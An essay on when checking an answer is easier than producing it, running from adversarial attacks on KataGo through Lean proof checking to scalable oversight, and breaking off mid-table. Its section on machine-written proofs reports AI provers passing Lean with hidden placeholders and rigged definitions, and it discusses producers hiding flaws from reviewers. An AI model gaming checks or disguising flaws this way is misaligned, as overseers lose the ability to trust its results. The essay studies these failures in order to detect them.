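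Later Go programs were much stronger than AlphaGo was in 2016, but they had weaknesses that ordinary games didn't reveal. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for positions that KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, misjudged. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although it played poorly enough that human amateurs could beat it. In its most successful strategy, it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it to win 14 out of 15 games without computer help during play.

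KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was accurate, but it couldn't predict the results against an opponent that searched for KataGo's errors. Asking another program might not have helped, because the same strategy worked against other leading Go programs. But a person could count the empty points next to the ring and see that KataGo was about to lose it. This takes only a few seconds and doesn't require playing as well as KataGo.

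## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Counting the empty points next to KataGo's ring of stones is much easier than playing as well as KataGo. *Verification asymmetry* is a difference in effort between producing an answer and checking it, in either direction. Here checking takes less effort, but in many other cases it doesn't.

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples of answers that are easier to check than to produce, and of some that aren't. Solving a sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only means confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, since the obvious check is to add them again. A diet of only bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but it would take years to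 find out whether it is good for people.

Whether checking is easier than producing also depends on what the validator wants to know. A team of engineers may need years to build a website like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly see whether it works, though checking whether it is secure is much harder. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* that code can be fairly easy to write even when ruling out security holes would require a full audit.

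### Finding and checking answers on the web

Zeng and colleagues counted how often AI agents called a web search tool to find an answer and to check one. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find, an agent running the language model GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. On GAIA, a benchmark that needed less searching, it averaged 17.4 and 10.6. An agent running another model, K2, averaged 6.2 and 5.8 on GAIA, so checking took almost as many calls as finding.

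Answers to BrowseComp questions are easy to check because each question lists conditions that the answer must meet. One question asks for a 1992 video game and gives clues about other games in its series, such as that the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Someone with a candidate answer can look up each clue. Confirming that no other game fits would be much harder, but with enough clues a second match is unlikely.

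When checks take little computing power, running them can be a better use of it than making more attempts. Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 answer each question eight times and took the most common answer, which was right 35.7% of the time. Adding 24 more attempts took about 560 extra calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Checking the original eight answers instead took about 100 calls and raised it to 45%. With only 100 questions, the difference between 40.8% and 45% could be due to chance, but checking used far fewer calls.

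### Recognising an answer and testing it

Some checks work only on answers the checker has already seen. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight language models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After further training on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

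This kind of recognition depends on having seen the fact before, so it doesn't help with an answer nobody has written down. Davidson and colleagues distinguish it from computational problems such as sudoku, where the rules let someone check a grid no one has seen before. They also describe an aesthetic version, in which people recognise great writing they couldn't produce. People can judge new work this way, but there is no objective measure of whether they are right.

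*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, on difficult mathematics, models judged the steps in their own solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps, with few exceptions. However, this comparison can make a useless checker look good. If only 30% of a model's steps are correct, a checker that calls every step wrong will be right 70% of the time. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the score a checker would get by always giving the more common verdict.

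### Making an answer easier to check

People can make an answer easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases for a programming problem. People can also start from the answer and build the problem from it. *RLVE* (2025) describes a program that creates sudoku puzzles by hiding cells in a completed grid, so it never has to solve one.

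A change in design can even reverse which is easier, producing an answer or checking it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike mentions that signing your name is much easier than working out whether a scribble is really your signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way. Anyone can check one, but forging one without the secret key is very hard.

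Learning how to check an answer can take more effort than producing it. In a 2022 discussion of the essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning how to recognise a good cipher. Even then, they couldn't prove that AES was secure. But what people learn about attacks also helps them judge later ciphers, so this preparation is more worthwhile when a validator has many similar answers to check.

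AI systems can help with the preparation, but they may do it badly. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models which judged individual programs fairly well were poor at writing tests for them. When the models wrote test suites in one go, without reasoning first, the suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The suites often tested for requirements that weren't in the problem.

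Discarding every test suite that rejected a program known to be correct reduced false rejections to 5% or less for most models, though only 5% to 39% of suites remained. This filtering is less useful for discovery, because an open problem has no known correct solution to test the suites against. The remaining suites were also less reliable on unfamiliar programs. False rejections rose from 1.0% to 6.4% when Chen and colleagues tried them on correct programs from outside the Qwen family of models.

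### Verifier's law

Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both possible and easy to check. Wei calls this *verifier's law*. The reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and a check can supply it. The law depends on five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution.
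- Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely matches the true quality of the solution.
- The check shows which of several solutions is better, and not only whether each one passes.

Wei's example is a geometry problem given to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeated guessing and checking. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A computer can quickly confirm that the 11 hexagons fit, and the size of the outer hexagon shows how good the solution is. Guessing a long random password meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, because anyone can check a guess in a second but a wrong guess gives no clue about how close it was.

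The fourth condition matters most to a validator because training or searching with a rough check can favour answers that pass without being good. Wei's law therefore describes which tasks AI can learn and does not justify trusting whatever passes.

The evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, as Wei also notes, so there are few to compare them with. The claim that AI will solve every problem that is solvable and easy to check is also hard to refute, because someone can always call an unsolved problem impossible.

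### Is checking easier in general?

NP, a class of yes-or-no problems in computer science, leads many people to think that checking an answer is usually easier than producing it. Whenever the answer to an NP problem is "yes", there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, if the question is whether a very large sudoku has a solution, the evidence is a completed grid. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

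In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this reasoning is circular. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that solutions are easy to check in general. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write a program that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt. Running a program may not reveal the answer either, because one that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

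Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Wentworth's post that a validator doesn't have to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall may be unable to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but they can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a validator who wants a program that halts can reject one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, and ask for another.

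A validator can also ask for evidence along with the answer. Another commenter gave the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. Anyone can easily make a very large one by multiplying two large primes, but recognising one from the product alone is very hard. If the producer also supplies the two primes, checking becomes easy. For example, anyone can confirm that 10,403 is 101 × 103.

Christiano's reply is convincing when a clear answer would be just as useful as an unclear one. Otherwise, the validator avoids false acceptances by making more false rejections. For example, a validator who accepts only programs without loops or other repetition can be sure that they all halt, but has to reject most useful software. Useful novel answers could be especially likely to be rejected, because an answer may be unclear when it uses ideas that are new to the validator.

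### A program with no security holes

Wentworth later gave a more practical example in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Suppose you hire a contractor to write part of an app. The contractor returns a lot of code, and you want to know whether it has any security holes.

A claim that a program has a security hole is fairly easy to check, because someone can demonstrate the hole by attacking the program. Christiano thinks this makes AI systems useful as checkers, since they can point out flaws that people would have missed. But a commenter objected that finding and fixing one hole after another never shows that none are left, because proving that a program is secure means ruling out every possible attack.

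A failed search for holes is evidence that there are none, but the evidence is weaker if someone has tried to hide them. Suppose half of all programs like this have a hole, and a reviewer finds it in 90% of those. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the program has a hole is about 9%. Now suppose the contractor hides holes so well that the reviewer finds them in only 20% of the programs that have one. After a clean review, the chance of a hole is about 44%.

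Christiano agrees that an attacker has an advantage, because the attacker can concentrate on one place while the defender has to protect everything, but argues that delegation can work if cheating has a meaningful chance of being caught, as with fraud. For example, if a reviewer has a 10% chance of catching each deliberate hole, a contractor who plants one in each of 20 programs has about an 88% chance of being caught at least once. That may deter the contractor, but it doesn't help if the first hole causes a disaster.

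Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about how well people can recognise a hidden flaw once someone points it out. Christiano looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought that laypeople could understand the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth replied that people wouldn't notice the most successful tricks, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggested testing whether there are flaws that take an hour, 10 hours or 100 hours to notice, which would be a better test than looking for a flaw that nobody could recognise.

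A validator can avoid some of these problems by restricting what the producer may submit. One commenter gave the example of websites that have users format posts with a simple system such as Markdown, because it is hard to confirm that arbitrary web code is harmless. Formal proof is the strongest version of this approach because a computer can check every step, though someone still has to decide what the proof should show.

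### Requirements nobody can state

Wentworth doubts that people can usually describe what they want. Stating the requirements for the contractor's code in a formal language could take as much work as writing the code, and the customer may not know all of them. Someone buying a fridge can check its size and price but can't write a test for whether it best serves their long-term values. A desk and chair may seem comfortable at first but hold a person's neck at a bad angle, and the person may not connect the later pain with the furniture.

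One reply to Wentworth's essay pointed out that choosing the best fridge isn't computationally hard in the way that a large sudoku is. Nobody knows how to state it as a computational problem, so more computing power wouldn't solve it and theorems about NP don't apply to it.

According to another reply, Wentworth confused two claims, that checking is *easier* than producing and that checking is *easy*. A buyer who can't spot every flaw in a fridge would find it even harder to build a better one. The reply is right that Wentworth's examples don't refute the first claim, which is the one that matters for whether delegation saves work. But a validator deciding whether to accept something also needs the check to be good enough, and a check that takes a tenth of the effort of producing could still miss a fatal flaw.

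Leike made a similar distinction in the 2022 discussion of using AI to do alignment research. He thought it unlikely that people could reliably reject every bad proposal, but was optimistic that people with AI assistance could evaluate proposals better than they could produce them. Christiano's view may be closer to this than Wentworth suggests. A commenter on Wentworth's essay said that Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy and considers it hard, for example, to tell whether someone is good at their job.

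### The economics of checking

Even when checking costs less than producing today, this may not last. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present a theoretical model in which production gets cheaper as computing power grows, but human checking doesn't. In simplified notation, their two costs are

cost to automate a task = H / (K × A)

cost to check the result = w × t / S

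Here H is how much information the task involves, K is computing power and A is the available knowledge. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is how long real-world results take to show whether the output was right. This may take milliseconds for an error in code but years for an investment in a new company.

Suppose automating a task costs $80 and checking the result costs $40. If computing power doubles three times, automation costs $10, but checking still costs $40. More experienced checkers don't necessarily lower that cost. In this model, an expert with twice the experience takes half as long, but if that expert charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more.

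Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because companies may use the output anyway. They define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that AI can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably check. The gap can understate the problem. If AI can do 60% of tasks and people can check 60%, the gap is zero. But if only 40% of tasks are in both groups, AI can do another 20% that nobody can afford to check.

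There may also be fewer experts to check answers in the future, because people often become experts by first doing routine work that could be automated. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes a related problem. If checking costs more than it is worth, buyers stop doing it and can no longer reward careful work. Careful producers then have to compete on price with people who generate nearly free output, and many leave the market. This effect may have a limit, because checking becomes more valuable as bad work becomes more common, at least while there is still enough good work to be worth finding.

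The main weakness of Catalini and colleagues' model is that it partly assumes its conclusion. Computing power doesn't appear in the formula for checking. When a computer takes over part of a check, for example by running tests on code, the model counts this as production. Human checking therefore remains the bottleneck even if computers do most of what we would normally call checking. The formula also counts waiting as work. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known, but an expert can do other things while waiting.

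The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects machine checking to spread from proofs and code to most knowledge work. Cunningham imagines a document with a checklist showing whether several AI models found it accurate, logically consistent, original and readable. Catalini and colleagues think this would create false confidence, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. This danger is smaller when the check runs code than when it relies on a model's opinion. Originality would be especially hard to confirm, because that requires showing that nobody has published the idea before.

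### What decides the direction

Small changes to a task can reverse the asymmetry or greatly change its size. Each row of the table changes one feature:

| Feature | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one example is enough | This program has a security hole, and here is an attack | This program has no security holes |
| Whether the answer comes with evidence | This number is a semiprime, and here are its factors | This number is a semiprime |
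| Whether anyone can state the standard | This fridge stays below 5°C | This is the best fridge for me |
| How soon the result appears | This recipe tastes good | This diet helps people live longer |
| Whether the producer wants to hide flaws | A colleague's honest mistake | A flaw that an attacker has disguised |
| Whether the check already exists | A problem with a good set of tests | A new kind of problem |

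The table omits surprise because an unexpected answer can be just as easy to check as an expected one. Multiplying 101 by 103 takes the same effort whether or not anyone expected 10,403 to be a semiprime. But an unlikely claim needs a check that accepts fewer wrong answers, and existing tests may not cover that kind of claim. A validator can sometimes deal with both problems by asking for the answer in a different form. For example, if a system concludes that a conjecture about whole numbers is false, the validator can ask for a counterexample, which may take only a moment to check.

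## What machine-checked proofs settle and what they leave to human readers

A counterexample may take only a moment to check, but some proofs are too long for anyone to read in full. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) describes a proof of a 1982 geometry theorem. The proof's source code, with supporting material, runs to more than 1.9 million lines. Readers can still know that the theorem follows, because a computer checked every step.

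### What a proof checker does

A *proof checker* is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows the rules of logic. In Lean, the proof checker most relevant here, an author (a person or an AI system) writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author starts from two numbers 2m and 2n, supplies m + n, and shows that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean rejects the proof if a step is missing or breaks a rule.

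Lean accepts a proof only if a small part of the program, called the *kernel*, has checked it. Authors often find proof steps with search programs and language models, which may make many mistakes. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these mistakes don't matter because the kernel checks whatever the tools produce. Lean can also list every axiom that a proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, including the axiom of choice.

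An unlikely claim needs a strict check, and Lean's kernel comes closer to providing one than any human referee. If experts gave a conjecture one chance in a million of being false and Lean accepts a disproof, the conjecture is false. If a system tries a million proofs and one passes, that proof is as good as if it had been the first attempt.

*Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) mentions that AI-written proofs may exploit holes in the kernel, which is itself a program. Running the same proof through a second, independently written kernel greatly reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to pass both.

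Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, point out that people who say a computer has "verified" a result can mean three things: that the proof is valid, that the formal statement matches the informal question (*statement fidelity*), or that the result matters. The proof checker's kernel establishes only that the proof is valid.

### Statements that say less than intended

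The twin prime conjecture says that pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, never run out. A faithful version is:

for every N, there is a prime p > N such that p + 2 is also prime.

If the author writes "there is an N" instead of "for every N", Lean will accept a one-line proof, because N = 1 and p = 3 satisfy the new statement. The proof is correct, but it shows only that at least one pair of twin primes exists.

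A statement can also be empty because nothing satisfies its conditions. Lean accepts this theorem:

`theorem demo (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)`

It is true that every natural number below 0 equals 7, because no natural number is below 0, but the same proof would show that every such number equals 8.

Contradictory conditions are harder to notice in real cases. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. Its translation back into ordinary language looked faithful, but two of the statement's conditions contradicted each other. The project now tests for this mechanically by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and checking whether the proof still works. If it does, the conditions are probably impossible to meet.

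Sometimes a statement looks right but means something different in Lean. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that has to formalise "3/2 = 1.5" but doesn't specify the type of number. Lean defaults to whole numbers, for which division rounds down, so the system ends up proving that 3/2 = 1.

Careful people make such mistakes too. Kallel and El Louadi take an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, that equal spheres can fill at most π/√18, or about 74%, of space. The proof bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The intended statement had one constant c for all arrangements of spheres, but the version that Thomas Hales proved lets c depend on the arrangement. If c = 10 worked for every arrangement, the density in a ball of radius 1,000 could exceed 74% by at most one percentage point. If some arrangement needs c =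 1,000,000, its bound at that radius exceeds 100% and is useless. Both versions give the same limit as the ball grows, so the conjecture is still proved, but only the intended one gives a single rate at which the bound approaches that limit for every arrangement.

### Shortcuts in machine-written proofs

AI systems also get Lean to accept proofs that don't establish what someone asked for. The simplest way is to use `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result for now. Searching the text for that word doesn't always catch it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports an audit of proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. In one setting, 44 proofs compiled and passed the text search, but 19 of them depended on a hidden placeholder. In the other three settings, the share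 was between 31% and 44%. The researchers caught these by having Lean list the axioms behind each proof, which include the placeholder by name.

That list doesn't expose a shortcut in a definition. If an author defines "prime" as "greater than 1", the twin prime conjecture becomes easy to prove from the standard axioms, since every p above 1 qualifies. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that in one group of AI research agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof.

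A validator who wrote the statement can catch many of these tricks by comparing it with the returned file. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) identifies nine kinds of fake proof that compile, and detects them by comparing the file's structure with that of the original problem. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a similar system that requires the file's opening to stay unchanged and forbids extra imports, because an imported file can redefine a term unnoticed. It then recompiles the file in a clean directory and checks its axioms.

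These comparisons require a trusted statement. When an AI system makes a discovery and writes the formal statement itself, there may be no trusted statement to compare it with, in which case a person has to read it.

### The unit distance proof

In May 2026, mathematicians accepted the disproof of the unit distance conjecture by reading it. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every positive ε. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed positive ε.

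Alon and colleagues published a shorter version of the proof on 20 May, the day of OpenAI's announcement. The paper has nine authors, and they had seen the proof earlier, although Kallel and El Louadi describe the paper as a verdict by five mathematicians within a day. Daniel Litt, one of the nine, recalls that OpenAI staff asked for a check because Litt knew the relevant number theory, and that Litt spent the following weekend looking for variations. The readers therefore had at least several days with the proof, and OpenAI had chosen some of them for their expertise.

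The proof was also unusually easy to check. Victor Wang, another coauthor, notes that it takes only a few pages for someone who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory, and suspects that people would have been less willing to check a longer argument. The proof combined known theorems in a new way. It controlled the behavior of many prime numbers in a sequence of number systems, and Will Sawin simplified it after reading it and seeing that one prime was enough.

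Melanie Matchett Wood warns that this success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for an AI system to convince people it has a proof than to find one. This is a serious problem for proofs in ordinary prose, which a reader may accept because they sound right. It matters much less for formal proofs, because how convincing a proof sounds doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts it.

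Formal versions of the unit distance proof soon followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one of 14,831 lines that assumes two older theorems about number systems. Its developers compared both theorems with the original publications by hand. A separate formalisation of about 33,000 lines relies on the same two theorems. Lean has therefore confirmed that the disproof follows if those theorems hold. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, labels such results "conditional" and keeps the label even after a person has checked the assumptions, so later readers can see what the proof depends on.

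### Ten results with certificates

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof that contained no placeholders and used only the three standard axioms. It put the statements in separate files from the proofs and supplied settings for an independent checker with a second kernel.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of this a person would have to read. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, or about 0.26% of the text. But the statements contained 218 definitions written for the project. A reader can rely on definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, because many people have already used them, but has to compare each new definition with the standard meaning of the term.

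A result about Ramsey numbers needed three new definitions, while one about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, needed 40, including definitions of Turing machines and NP. If the definition of NP is wrong, a proof that a problem is NP-hard shows something else. Some new definitions are unavoidable because Mathlib doesn't cover all of mathematics, but Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist. This could make the files longer but easier to check.

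OpenAI's records listed the project as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents did the recorded review. Kallel and El Louadi note that people may also have read the statements without recording that they did. But an outside validator could see only the recorded review, and an AI reviewer may share the misunderstandings of the system that wrote the statements.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

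One of the ten results disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. From any group, a mathematical object that describes symmetries, mathematicians can build a *group von Neumann algebra*, and very different groups often give the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens for groups that have property (T), a kind of rigidity, and also meet the infinite conjugacy class condition, which roughly requires a group to be very far from commutative. OpenAI's formal theorem is that infinitely many different groups have both properties and the same algebra.

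Within a day, a critique appeared that claimed the groups didn't meet the infinite conjugacy class condition. A mathematician at OpenAI disputed it, and other commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique looked machine-generated, and its author's stated institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models to decide, but Kallel and El Louadi write that after four weeks the public record still contained no verdict from a specialist who had read the 223-line formal statement.

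It seems that reading the statement could have settled this dispute. Kallel and El Louadi think it couldn't have, because the dispute was about how the groups were constructed. But the theorem is that groups with certain properties exist, and if the definitions of those properties are right, the kernel has already confirmed that the constructed groups have them. A critic would have to find a mistake in a definition, and Kallel and El Louadi say that the file uses the standard definition of the infinite conjugacy class condition. OpenAI's written account could still have a gap that the formal proof doesn't have.

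The usual definition of property (T) refers to all the ways a group can act on certain infinite-dimensional spaces, but the formal version includes only spaces up to a certain size. An expert has to decide whether leaving out the larger spaces matters. For a countable group it should not, because a failure on a large space would also occur on a smaller space inside it.

Later work made the dispute much less important. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, report that a mathematician named Zhou, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, had independently found two different groups with both properties and the same algebra. One such pair refutes the conjecture, so the conjecture would be false even if OpenAI's argument had a flaw. As of 10 September, nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim that there is an infinite family.

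Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem. This is weaker evidence than 18 independent verifications because some reviewers checked only parts of a proof, the Connes result had just one assessment, and Sienicki and Sienicki had helped write some of the reviews they were judging. Other researchers' results also provide support. For the closest vector problem, OpenAI had shown that it is hard to approximate the answer even to within a factor of n^(1/400). A later paper raised this factor to almost n^(1/8). If the later theorem is correct and uses the same definitions, it implies OpenAI's.

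One review in the collection almost led to a false rejection. The reviewer found what looked like a serious error in a result about quantum games. The manuscript used a bar over a symbol to mean the probability of *losing* a round, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was correct for the formula without the bar but didn't apply to the one in the paper, and the reviewer later withdrew it.

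### Can a machine check what a statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that nobody can ever mechanise the check for statement fidelity. They draw on a debate about whether people could prove computer programs correct. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust theorems because many people read, simplify, teach and use them. They said long formal proofs about programs don't go through this process because nobody wants to read them. In 1988, James Fetzer added that a proof can relate one formal object to another, but can't show that either matches something outside the formal system, such as the behaviour of a physical computer.

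Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's point to mathematical questions. To prove that a formal statement means the same as an informal question, a validator needs a formal version of the question. But then the validator has to know whether that version is faithful, which is the original problem. At some point, someone has to judge whether a formal sentence means what people intended.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were too pessimistic about unread proofs, because the kernel gives us good reason to believe that a conclusion follows even if nobody reads the argument. But as Kallel and El Louadi point out, someone who follows a proof has to understand the objects in it, and will often notice if the statement is wrong. When a computer verifies the steps instead, people lose this accidental check and have to read the statement deliberately.

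Fetzer's argument shows that fidelity can't be formally proved, but not that only people can judge it. A mathematician who compares a formal statement with a textbook doesn't prove that they match, and can be mistaken. A language model can make the same comparison, and researchers can measure how often it is right.

AI reviewers already find mistakes that people miss. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalised and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading journal, then had AI models look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, and the researchers confirmed these mistakes. In seven other cases, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false.

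*AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI system working on them. The system kept failing to prove the statements and proposed more and more drastic changes to the proofs. A person eventually found counterexamples. Repeated failure by a capable system to prove a statement is therefore a reason to check whether the statement is true.

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen et al., 2026) tested six models on 197 cases from real Lean projects, 110 of which didn't match their informal source. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time. Its published scores imply that it caught 92 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 faithful statements. If 22% of statements were wrong, as in the *Annals* sample, and the model performed equally well on them, about 5% of the statements it passed would still be wrong. That is a useful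 improvement, but far from the near certainty the kernel provides. The model's score may be too high or too low, because another AI model supplied the reference answers and a person reviewed only the uncertain ones.

Tests that ignore the informal question catch much less. *ProofPatch* (2026) automatically looks for counterexamples, contradictory conditions and conditions that make no difference. Its tests for counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements, 45 of them correctly, but found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. This supports the core of Fetzer's argument, because nothing in a formal statement shows what its author meant. A language model can do better only because it also reads the informal text.

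Software can also reduce how much people have to read. If a definition appears only inside a theorem's proof, an error in it can't change the theorem's meaning. Yanahama and Sannai's tool removes such definitions from the reading list. In a project on Brownian motion, one theorem depended on 227 items, but only 14 could affect its meaning. The reduction was much smaller, 27% on average, in a cryptography project where most of the content was in the definitions.

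People can reuse their judgements too. If an author proves in Lean that a new definition is equivalent to the one in Mathlib, readers don't have to assess the new one separately. The effort of reading a statement should therefore fall as the library grows, although Kallel and El Louadi treat it as roughly constant. New ideas will still take the most effort to check, because they are the least likely to be in the library.

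### Accepting the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce an infinite quantity in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

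Three days later, the Clay Institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that it would take its time evaluating what OpenAI had achieved and who deserved the credit. At the end of September, mathematicians were still reading the 166-page report and comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim.

A formal statement can be faithful to a problem's official wording without answering the question most people were asking. The official Navier–Stokes problem has several versions, and some allow an outside force. OpenAI answered those, but most people who talk about the problem mean the versions without a force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A force of zero is also smooth, so their proof covers the version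 with a force too, provided the two proofs otherwise make the same assumptions.

In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. Lean could check that the theory met a formal definition, but physicists and mathematicians had to agree that the definition described the theory they cared about.

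### Whether a result matters

Lean accepts a trivial theorem as readily as an important one. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems and was one of the nine authors on the unit distance proof, asks whether an AI proof has taught mathematicians anything new about its subject. His answer for that proof was a qualified yes. The proof showed that number theory is more useful for such problems than people had suspected, but it didn't introduce powerful new tools for geometry.

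A result's importance can also change after its proof appears. In the version Alon and colleagues published, the exponent exceeded 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which was enough to refute the conjecture but barely narrowed the range for the true exponent. A week later, Senger (2026) reported in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin had already raised the exponent to about 1.014. The best known upper bound is still 4/3.

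Originality needs a separate check. Wood noted that OpenAI's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. A human author might not have known about that work, but a language model has probably read it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly found that reviewers of one of the August results had no doubts about the proof but thought OpenAI should distinguish its new constructions from the established methods behind them.

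Some of the best evidence that a result is important comes from how other people use it. One of the August proofs constructed a *non-sofic* group, meaning one that finite structures can't approximate in a certain way. By the end of August, two other papers had used its method to construct more examples. Adapting the method required understanding the definitions and the main idea, so these papers are also evidence that the formal statement meant what mathematicians thought it did.

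## How a weaker judge can check a stronger system

A computer can check a formal proof that nobody has read, but most claims have no formal version. A person judging such a claim can still question the system that made it. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s using *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier* that a statement is true. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover can have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

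Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend says that two balls that look identical to you have different colours. You put the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask your friend whether you did. If the balls have the same colour, your friend can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers you can be confident that the colours differ, even though you can't see the difference.

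Interactive proofs are one basis for *scalable oversight*, which means methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, often with AI help.

### Settling a dispute about a million steps

The judge's task is much easier when two systems disagree and one of them is honest. Suppose two AI systems add up a list of 1,048,576 payments and report different totals. The judge has the list but no time to add it up. Instead, the judge asks both systems for their running total halfway through. If they agree, the dispute must be about the second half, and if they disagree, there is a dispute within the first half. The judge then halves the disputed part again. If the dishonest system first departs from the true total at payment 700,000, the questions go like this:

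| Question | Running total after payment | Do they agree? | Payments still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | yes | 524,288 |
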